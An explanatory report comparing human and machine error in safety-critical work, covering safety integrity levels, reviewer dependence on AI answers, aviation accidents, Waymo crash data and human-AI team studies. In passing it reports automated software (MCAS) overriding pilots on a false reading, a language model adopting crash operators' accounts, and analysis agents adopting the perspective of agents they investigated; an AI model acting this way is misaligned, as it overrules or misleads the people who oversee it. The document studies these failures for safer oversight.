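The main international standard for safety systems, IEC 61508, deals with the two kinds of failure in different ways. It applies to functions such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs, and the more a plant depends on a function to prevent harm, the higher the level it needs. For functions that a plant needs only occasionally, the levels correspond to these average probabilities of failure:

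| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers can calculate the hardware's contribution. Suppose a valve fails at a rate *λ* of once in 100 years, and technicians test it every year. If it fails, nobody notices until the next test, which on average is half a year away. With *T* as the time between tests, the average chance that the valve is broken when needed is therefore

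*λT*/2 = 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005,

which is in the range for SIL 2. Now add a second valve, so that either one can stop the flow. If they fail independently, the average chance that both are broken is

(*λT*)²/3 ≈ 0.00003,

which is good enough for SIL 4.

But two identical valves in the same pipe don't fail independently. The same dirt can block both, or the same technician can fit both wrongly. Engineers often allow for these common-cause failures by assuming that a fraction of failures, *β*, disables both valves at once. If *β* is 5 per cent, common causes add 0.05 × 0.005, or 0.00025, to the probability that both valves fail. The total is then about 0.00028, more than eight times as high as before, which lowers the system to SIL 3. Nearly all of that probability comes from common causes, so a third identical valve would barely help.

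Human error belongs in the same calculation. *Accounting for Human Error Probability in SIL Verification*, from the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, argues that human error during testing and maintenance can account for most of the chance that a safety function fails. Suppose technicians must switch off both valves for the yearly test and switch them back on afterwards. Switching them back on is again a case of restoring a system by following procedures, for which HEART's basic error probability is 0.003. If nobody would notice the mistake until the next test, including it in the calculation raises the chance of failure from 0.00028 to about 0.0033. The system then meets only SIL 2, and more than nine-tenths of its chance of failure comes from technicians forgetting to switch the valves back on.

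For software, engineers have no *λ* to put into the formula. They could run the program until it fails, but tests for the higher levels would take impractically long. IEC 61508 therefore sets out how developers should work, with stricter demands at higher levels. Developers write down exactly what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code and the tests, review the code and have independent assessors examine the results. A program meets the demands of SIL 3 if its developers worked in this way, whether or not anyone has watched it succeed in thousands of real emergencies.

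### Why learned systems fit badly

These practices depend on a specification. Developers can require a program to close a valve within two seconds of the pressure passing a limit, then check that it does. Nobody can write an equally exact requirement for an agent that looks for root causes. If engineers could list the right answer for every possible set of logs, they would not need the agent. Reviewers also can't inspect the agent as they would code, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and they can't match individual numbers to requirements.

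A learned system may also receive inputs unlike anything in its training data. A conventional program can reject a temperature reading of 900 degrees from a sensor that only goes up to 200. A language model that reads logs from an unfamiliar system will usually produce a fluent answer, and may give no sign that the logs were unusual.

An AI agent's errors can depend on wording and context. If an engineer asks why the database failed, the question suggests an answer, and the agent may look harder at the database than if the engineer had asked why customers couldn't pay. Including an unrelated incident in the agent's instructions can also change its answer. A tester who has checked one wording can't assume the result holds for others.

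A language model's errors are partly like random failures, which come and go between runs, and partly like systematic faults, which recur almost every time the model reads the same logs. Suppose an operator runs the agent three times and takes the majority answer, and that the agent gives the same wrong answer whenever it is wrong. If it misreads a log in 10 per cent of runs, the majority answer will be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If it does so in 90 per cent of runs, that rises to 97.2 per cent. Repetition therefore removes most of the random errors but makes the systematic ones look more certain, because the runs agree.

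The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in functions at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 or above. Standards bodies have since begun to publish guidance for learned systems. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It divides AI into systems that developers can assure with existing safety standards, systems that need extra measures, and systems for which no adequate measures are known. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025.

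These documents mostly extend the older approach. Developers are expected to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to justify their training data as well as their tests. The documents have no table of basic error probabilities for learned systems, as HEART does for people.

The ISO/IEC report also describes putting a conventional program around the AI to limit or override it. Engineers can then base their safety case on the conventional program, which they know how to assure. This works well when a simple rule can recognise a dangerous output. For example, a program can stop an agent from restarting more than one server at a time. But it can't check whether the agent has correctly identified the faulty server, so it makes the agent's repairs safer without making its diagnoses more accurate.

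### Equal error rates can hide unequal risks

Suppose an operator can measure error rates accurately and finds that her engineer and her AI are each wrong in four investigations out of 100. The AI could still do much more harm if colleagues catch more of the engineer's mistakes and the AI's uncaught mistakes take longer to fix.

| | Engineer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions in 100 investigations | 4 | 4 |
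| Caught before anyone acts on them | 3 | 1 |
| Hours lost to each one that is not caught | 10 | 20 |
| Total hours lost | 10 | 60 |

Colleagues might catch more of an engineer's errors than an AI's, because the engineer sounds doubtful when she is unsure, while the AI writes with the same assurance whether it is right or wrong. An AI's errors might also do more harm if it sometimes invents evidence and sends the team to an unrelated part of the system. But an agent that records every step may be easier to check than an engineer who worked from memory, and an exhausted engineer may defend a bad diagnosis for hours. An operator who records when each error was found and what harm it did can learn whose errors are harder to catch and more harmful on her own team.

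Recovery matters as much as detection. In another of the NRC's simulated accidents, the steam generators lost their water supply, and crews had to start an emergency method of cooling the reactor before the generators ran dry. In the harder version, false readings hid the falling water level, and seven of ten crews missed the deadline. Counting only missed deadlines would give a failure rate of 70 per cent, but all seven crews still started the cooling in time to prevent damage to the reactor core.

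Copies of an agent can all make the same mistake on the same day, so their errors are more likely than engineers' errors to overwhelm the people who have to fix them.

### A person who checks an AI

Many operators hope to reduce the risk by having an engineer review the AI's conclusions. This review helps less if the engineer misses the same things as the AI.

Suppose an AI misses the true cause in 2 per cent of cases, and an engineer working alone misses it in 5 per cent. If their misses are independent, both will miss it in 0.1 per cent of cases (0.02 × 0.05), or ten in 10,000 investigations.

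But a reviewer usually sees the AI's answer first, and people tend to follow a machine's answer. If the AI misses 2 per cent of causes and the reviewer catches only 40 per cent of those misses, 1.2 per cent of causes (0.02 × 0.6) get past both. That is 120 in 10,000 investigations, twelve times the ten that the company would expect if it assumed the reviewer's errors were independent of the AI's. The review is still useful, since 200 would get through without it. But a company that planned for ten will have far too few people ready to deal with the consequences.

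THERP has a way of describing this. If *k* is the chance that the second person errs when working independently, and *a* is the degree of dependence, the chance that the second errs after the first has erred is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*k*.

Analysts choose *a* from five levels. Applied to the reviewer, these give:

| Dependence | *a* | Reviewer misses what the AI missed | Both miss the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
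| Zero | 0 | 5% | 0.10% |
| Low | 1/20 | 9.8% | 0.20% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 18.6% | 0.37% |
| High | 1/2 | 52.5% | 1.05% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 2.00% |

The reviewer who misses 60 per cent of the AI's errors has an *a* of about 0.58, slightly above THERP's "high" level. The choice of level matters much more than her own error rate. If *k*, her error rate when working alone, fell from 5 to 2.5 per cent while *a* stayed at 0.58, the share of causes that both she and the AI miss would fall only from 1.2 to about 1.18 per cent.

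The values of *a* have little evidence behind them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gives no documented basis for them and recommends revising them when data become available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park estimated *a* from the errors of students running a simplified reactor simulator, and got values from 20 to 100 per cent for eight pairs of actions. Each value rests on only one or two occasions when a student failed at both actions. The list includes no pair without such a double failure, so it may make dependence look stronger than it usually is.

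The crews who missed their deadline show that dependence can also be much weaker than analysts expect. Most of the teams in the NRC study used a model based on THERP's to predict how often a crew that had missed the deadline would go on to fail completely, and their predictions were too pessimistic. The study suggests that new information and changing conditions can offset the effect of the first mistake. NRC has since developed a model of dependence that accounts for how the first failure changes the situation for the next action. Similarly, the reviewer's independence depends partly on what she sees. She may find information in the original logs that could correct the AI's mistake, but she has no such information if she reads only the AI's report.

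Even a reviewer who never sees the AI's answer will not be fully independent of it, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose one case in ten has incomplete logs. The AI misses 20 per cent of these causes and none of the others, which makes 2 per cent overall. The engineer, working alone, misses 32 per cent of the causes in cases with incomplete logs and 2 per cent of the rest, which makes 5 per cent overall. Neither influences the other, but both will miss the cause in

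0.1 × 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.0064,

or 0.64 per cent of all cases. That is more than six times the 0.1 per cent that the two averages suggest.

A second AI would work from the same incomplete logs. An identical copy may also repeat most of the first one's systematic errors, which would put it near the bottom of the table.

The operator can measure the dependence between the AI's errors and the reviewer's directly by counting how many of the AI's known misses the reviewer also missed. But a good AI makes few misses to count. An AI that misses 2 per cent of causes will miss about 20 in 1,000 investigations. If the reviewer also misses 12 of those 20, the best estimate of the share that both miss is 60 per cent of the AI's misses, but the true share could plausibly be between 36 and 81 per cent.

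## Where machines have taken over decisions, who errs more?

Few companies have counted enough errors to know whether their engineers or their AI do better. Aviation and driving have much longer records, because investigators examine accidents in public and can often establish what the machine and the people did, and in what order. In aviation, people have died both after crews ignored a machine and after a machine overrode the crew. Driving also has counts of crashes per mile, so researchers can compare people's error rates with a machine's.

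### The collision over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev airliner carrying 60 passengers were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and calls out instructions to climb or descend if a collision seems close. The two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

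BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last 50 seconds from the recorders.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | Controller instructs the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend"; the captain complies | TCAS: "climb"; the crew has begun to descend |
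| 33 | | A co-pilot points out the TCAS instruction; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | Crew reports its descent, but the controller does not take it in | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

The controller was working alone at two workstations because his colleague was resting, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had taken the main telephone lines and part of the radar system out of service, and he did not know that this had disabled his visual collision warning. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

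The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but it might still have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The TCAS instructions would have sent the aircraft in opposite directions. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

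Both crews therefore needed the same rule, but they did not have one. The Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) rules were ambiguous, and national regulators and equipment makers interpreted them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO now gives TCAS priority too, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on the pilots' website Code7700.

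A rule that always favoured the controller would also have had both crews follow the same source, but it would have defeated the purpose of TCAS. The system issues an instruction only when the normal means of keeping aircraft apart has probably failed. If the controller then had priority, his late or mistaken instruction would override the safeguard against his mistakes. He also can't coordinate the crews as well as TCAS can, because he speaks to them one at a time and works from a radar picture that is several seconds old.

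Other incidents supported the rule. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was already preparing its *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) when the aircraft collided. The bulletin describes seven encounters. In five, crews responded badly to TCAS and reduced safety, and in the other two, an accurate response greatly improved it. In the first of the five, a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS. Seven selected examples can't give an error rate, but they suggest the Tupolev crew's dilemma was not a freak event.

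### The 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a machine could override pilots without a comparable justification. The aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. It tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

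On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. Acting on that reading, MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots kept correcting it until they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, MCAS acted on another false reading and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157 people.

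Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing assumed that if the software activated by mistake, a crew would recognise a familiar kind of tail fault and deal with it within seconds. But the faulty sensor also set off several other alarms, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested its assumption with those alarms sounding.

One crew did stop MCAS. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and a different crew switched off the motor that moved the tail and flew on safely. The Ethiopian crew tried this too, following advice that Boeing issued after the first crash. But by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide and approved its return only after Boeing redesigned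 MCAS.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed, and the flight computers switched to a mode that does not prevent a stall. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The captain was on his rest break, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night.

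One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which is how to recover from a stall, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The airspeed tubes had cleared within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. All 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

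The autopilot was right to stop flying on unreliable readings, whereas MCAS kept acting on a false one. But a safe handover also requires someone who can take over, and French investigators found that the co-pilots had never practised hand-flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Bainbridge had described this problem 26 years earlier.

### When a machine should have priority

The case for giving TCAS priority is strong because it does a narrow job with better information than the people it instructs. It measures the other aircraft's position directly and receives data on which way the other crew has been told to go. MCAS also had a narrow job, but it had worse information than its pilots. It did not compare its sensor's reading with that of the second sensor, while the pilots could see from their other instruments that something was wrong.

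Pilots also keep some control when TCAS has priority. They know the system is there, carry out its instructions themselves, and may refuse one that would be dangerous. MCAS moved the tail by itself and did so again after the pilots had corrected it, and the Lion Air crew had never heard of it. On Air France 447, the crew was not ready to take over when the autopilot disconnected, but no machine overruled them.

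TCAS deserved priority even though it was imperfect. Engineers later improved its software to reverse an instruction more readily when one crew fails to comply.

An operator could apply the same reasoning to an AI that is allowed to block a repair or overrule an engineer. There is a case for giving the AI priority if it has checked logs that the engineer hasn't seen and she can refuse its decision, but not if it relies on a single reading that she has good reason to think is wrong.

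These accidents don't establish whether humans or machines err more often. Accident reports cover the flights that went wrong and omit the thousands on which a pilot or a machine prevented a crash. Researchers also need to know how often things go right to make the comparison.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which counts every crash of a given severity that involved one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

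| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from treating Waymo's crashes as random events and the human rate as exact, so they reflect only the uncertainty from the small number of crashes. Three crashes are enough to show a large reduction in serious injuries because human drivers would have had many more.

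The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and injured pedestrians in seven crashes instead of 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, from 169 to 88. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

In most of these crashes, someone else probably drove into the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. If Waymo's cars were provoking such crashes by braking abruptly, one would expect other drivers to hit them more often than they hit human-driven cars.

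Waymo has an interest in these results. Its methods have passed peer review, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), whose lead author, Kristofer Kusano, works for the company. That study covered 56.7 million miles and, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92 per cent fewer involving pedestrians. The newer figures are very similar and cover almost five times as many miles.

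*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent check by the insurer-funded IIHS, reports 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, a reduction of 68 per cent. With 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent, allowing for chance alone.

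The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human one, but the study covered only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate, that distance would produce two or three crashes, so the result is almost no evidence of how Waymo compares with human drivers in Austin.

### How to count a crash

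The human crash rates in these comparisons need as much scrutiny as Waymo's. Waymo calculates them from police crash records and state mileage figures, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. This matters because busy districts have more crashes. The mileage figures don't allow a similar adjustment for time of day.

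How much safer Waymo's cars appear depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. The cars have almost the same rate of injury crashes in San Francisco as in Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The estimated human rates are 6.71 and 1.95, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco and the 71 per cent reduction in Phoenix.

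Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for crashes never reported to the police, which it assumes are 32 per cent of all injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

Another problem is that a driverless taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering every company that reports driverless crashes to the US government, found that about half of the driverless vehicles that crashed had no passengers. Among the more severe crashes involving driverless vehicles, 28 per cent injured someone, compared with 44 per cent when the vehicle was occupied.

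A rough test is to increase Waymo's injury crashes in the same proportion to account for its empty cars, and to remove the adjustment for unreported human crashes. The reduction is then about 59 per cent, which is still large. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

Waymo must report even minor contact to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report a dented bumper to anyone. To decide which crashes to count, IIHS researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that data on autonomous vehicles is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

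This criticism is fair, but we can estimate how much it matters. IIHS judged about 22 per cent of the crashes reportable, and Jang, using similar criteria, put the figure at about 27 per cent. Applying the higher figure to Waymo would turn its 64 crashes into about 79 and reduce its advantage from 68 to 61 per cent. The advantage would disappear only if about 68 per cent of the crashes were reportable.

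IIHS warned that reading every description by hand is unsustainable as the number of crashes grows. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read them. The physical damage showed that the driverless vehicle had struck the other one in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these. The vehicles' operators had written the descriptions, and the model's answers tended to follow their version of events, just as METR's analysis agents had adopted the perspective of the agents they were investigating. Jang therefore used recorded contact points to estimate how often the driverless vehicle struck the other in rear-end crashes, but still relied on the model to sort crashes by type.

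Comparing a company's crashed vehicles with the total number of crashes can make human drivers look safer than they are. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Companies count their own crashed vehicles, so the 3.3 figure is the right comparison. IIHS's figure for Waymo is 1.28, which is 61 per cent lower. Using the 1.9 figure instead would suggest a reduction of only 33 per cent.

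A harder problem is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The comparison is useful to a city estimating what would happen if Waymo replaced ordinary driving, but not to a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo instead. If such drivers crashed half as often as average, Waymo's 82 per cent reduction would shrink to 64 per cent when measured against them. Waymo says it would like to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober people drive.

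### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are too rare for Waymo to make a similar claim about them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, cars that killed nobody would have to drive

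3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was no higher. Estimating their rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as people, they would need 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

The result depends on the human death rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. The lower rate would require 272 million miles without a death, and the higher rate 214 million.

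Waymo has now driven about that far, but its cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car ran into a line of vehicles that included an empty, stationary Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck him. These crashes belong in the comparison because the human rate also includes deaths that a particular driver could not have prevented.

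With two deaths, Kalra and Paddock's test would require about 578 million miles, more than twice what Waymo had driven. The test is somewhat too strict, because its human rate counts each death once, even if several vehicles were involved. That rate also includes rural roads and freeways that the taxis rarely or never use. But Waymo itself says it has not driven enough to detect a difference in deaths.

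The miles driven so far therefore support a strong claim about injuries, but not yet one about deaths. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since similar crashes cause both. However, a rare fault could kill people without changing the injury rate much, particularly at freeway speeds, which the comparison excludes.

### Failures that the average conceals

Several recalls and investigations concern behaviour that rarely appears in crash statistics. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. In Austin, the school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars, one of them while a pupil was crossing, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo completed a software repair in November 2025, but most of the violations came after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety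 violations*. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

In June 2026, Waymo also recalled more than 3,800 taxis because they might enter closed freeway construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past ramp closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, California barred the taxis from its freeways after repeated incidents, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide.

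Waymo then issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One again concerned closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision in which a taxi obeyed a police officer's hand signals until something blocked its view of the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

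A car that wrongly passes a school bus without hitting anyone still adds safe miles to Waymo's record. The injury rate can therefore improve while the cars keep making an error that might eventually kill a child. Such an error is also a common-cause failure, because every car runs similar software.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, more than 40 million times a year according to an estimate by an association of American school transport officials. Nobody has measured both rates in the same way, so it is unclear whether Waymo's cars are worse. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while accepting human drivers' deadly record. He is right that perfection is the wrong standard for deciding whether to use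 them, but a regulator can accept that the cars are safer on average and still require Waymo to correct a known fault.

### The 94 per cent claim

Santokh Singh's short 2015 report for NHTSA used a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators had assigned each crash one "critical reason", usually the last failure in the chain of events that led to it. They assigned it to the driver in 94 per cent of cases. Singh warned that the critical reason was not meant to be read as the cause of the crash or as assigning fault, but supporters of self-driving cars often cite the figure as the share of crashes caused by human error.

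The last failure is often only one of several. Suppose a driver looks away for two seconds on an unlit road with a high speed limit, and hits a man crossing there because the nearest crossing is half a mile away. The survey would probably record the driver's inattention as the critical reason. But a street light, a lower limit or a nearer crossing might also have saved the man, and the survey's method leaves their absence out of the total.

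Removing the driver would also not remove 94 per cent of crashes, because the computer that replaces the driver makes errors too. In 2020, IIHS researchers estimated that cars that saw better than people and never became drunk or tired would prevent only about a third of crashes. To prevent most of the rest, the cars would also have to make more cautious choices, such as driving more slowly than many people do. The crash comparison for Waymo suggests that its cars do better than the one-third estimate, but the 94 per cent figure is not evidence for this.

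### Who gets the blame

When a person and a machine share a task, investigators who look for the last failure often find that the person made it. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

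Air France 447 is one of Elish's main examples. The co-pilots flew a working aircraft into the sea, but automation had done most of their flying for years, they lacked training in taking over from it, and the stall warning stopped as the stall grew worse. Calling the crash pilot error leaves this out. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's chief executive said that the pilots had not completely followed the company's procedures. This was partly true, but it drew attention away from the software that had made those procedures necessary.

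In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, deserved part of the blame but carried too much of it. She was looking at her phone, but the car's software had not been designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected her job, but Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that hardly ever needs help, which people do badly.

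Investigators and courts can also blame the people who created the conditions for a failure. At Überlingen, the controller was the person closest to the failure, and the father of one of the victims later killed him. But BFU also listed unclear TCAS rules and managers' tolerance of controllers working night shifts alone among the causes. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company, three of them managers.

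Blaming the person closest to a failure also distorts the count of who errs more. Suppose an AI agent identifies a healthy server as the cause of an outage, an engineer approves the repair, and the repair causes a second outage. If the company records this only as the engineer's mistake, the agent's error doesn't count against it. After a year of such records, the company could conclude that it should give the agent more authority and the engineers less.

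## What helps operators rely on AI only when it is right?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. An engineer who reviews an AI's findings ought to do better than either of them alone, because she can keep its right answers and correct its wrong ones, but in most experiments this doesn't happen.

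The researchers measured these differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. The combination did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07). If results follow a bell curve, −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results.

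People and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). In one of the studies, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answers with 69 per cent. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. If their errors were independent, either the person or the AI, or both, had the right answer for about 88 per cent of the reviews and 95 per cent of the birds. People who knew the subject were better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

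Human review helped accuracy least where the AI was better at the job than people, which is a problem for operators who give an AI the lead for that reason. Review may still be worthwhile if it stops the most harmful errors, but an average score doesn't show whether it does.

Combinations also did better at creating content (0.19) than at choosing between options (−0.27), although the gain for creation could be due to chance. An operator who approves or rejects a root cause is choosing between options.

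The problem doesn't seem to be fading as AI improves, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI. Using the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, they found an overall loss of 0.35 when people and AI worked together, compared with the better of the two alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the studies differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the reason.

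### Breast screening in Sweden

A person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input in more than 95 per cent of the combinations in the 2024 analysis. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, also used AI to decide how much human attention each case should get.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every scan in the group without AI. In the other group, the AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

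The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports this as a 12 per cent reduction, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so there may have been no reduction. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 per cent worse, and it did.

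Radiologists with AI also found 338 cancers at screening, compared with 262 without it, and false positives were about as common in both groups. The share of cancers caught at screening rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. This rise came mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than from a large drop in missed cancers, as only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Even with no fewer interval cancers, the extra detections would have raised the share to about 78 per cent. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding those early may save lives, though some might never have caused harm.

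The strongest result for an operator comes from the trial in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, where AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44 per cent with no measurable increase in missed cancers. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it can't show whether radiologists using AI did better than either would alone. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from that of marking them, and it used one AI system with fairly experienced radiologists in one country. Still, the trial involved real patients, and AI saved skilled people's time while at least one person read every scan.

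### Showing how confident the AI is

If an AI is less confident when it is wrong, an operator can accept its confident answers and check the rest. But confidence displays made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which the AI's confidence in each answer barely affected people's trust, while its stated and observed accuracy had a much larger effect.

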